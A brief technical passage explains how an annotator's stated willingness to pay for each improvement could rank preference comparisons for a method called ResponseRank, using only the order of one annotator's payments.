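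Payments offer another way to rank comparisons by importance. Suppes and Winet proposed comparing utility differences by what someone would pay for each improvement, which requires only the order of the payments. Biases that distort the ratios between one annotator's stated payments don't necessarily change their order, so ResponseRank could use that order without treating $20 as ten times $2. Each annotator would still have to judge a mixture of prompts, because ResponseRank never compares payments from different annotators.
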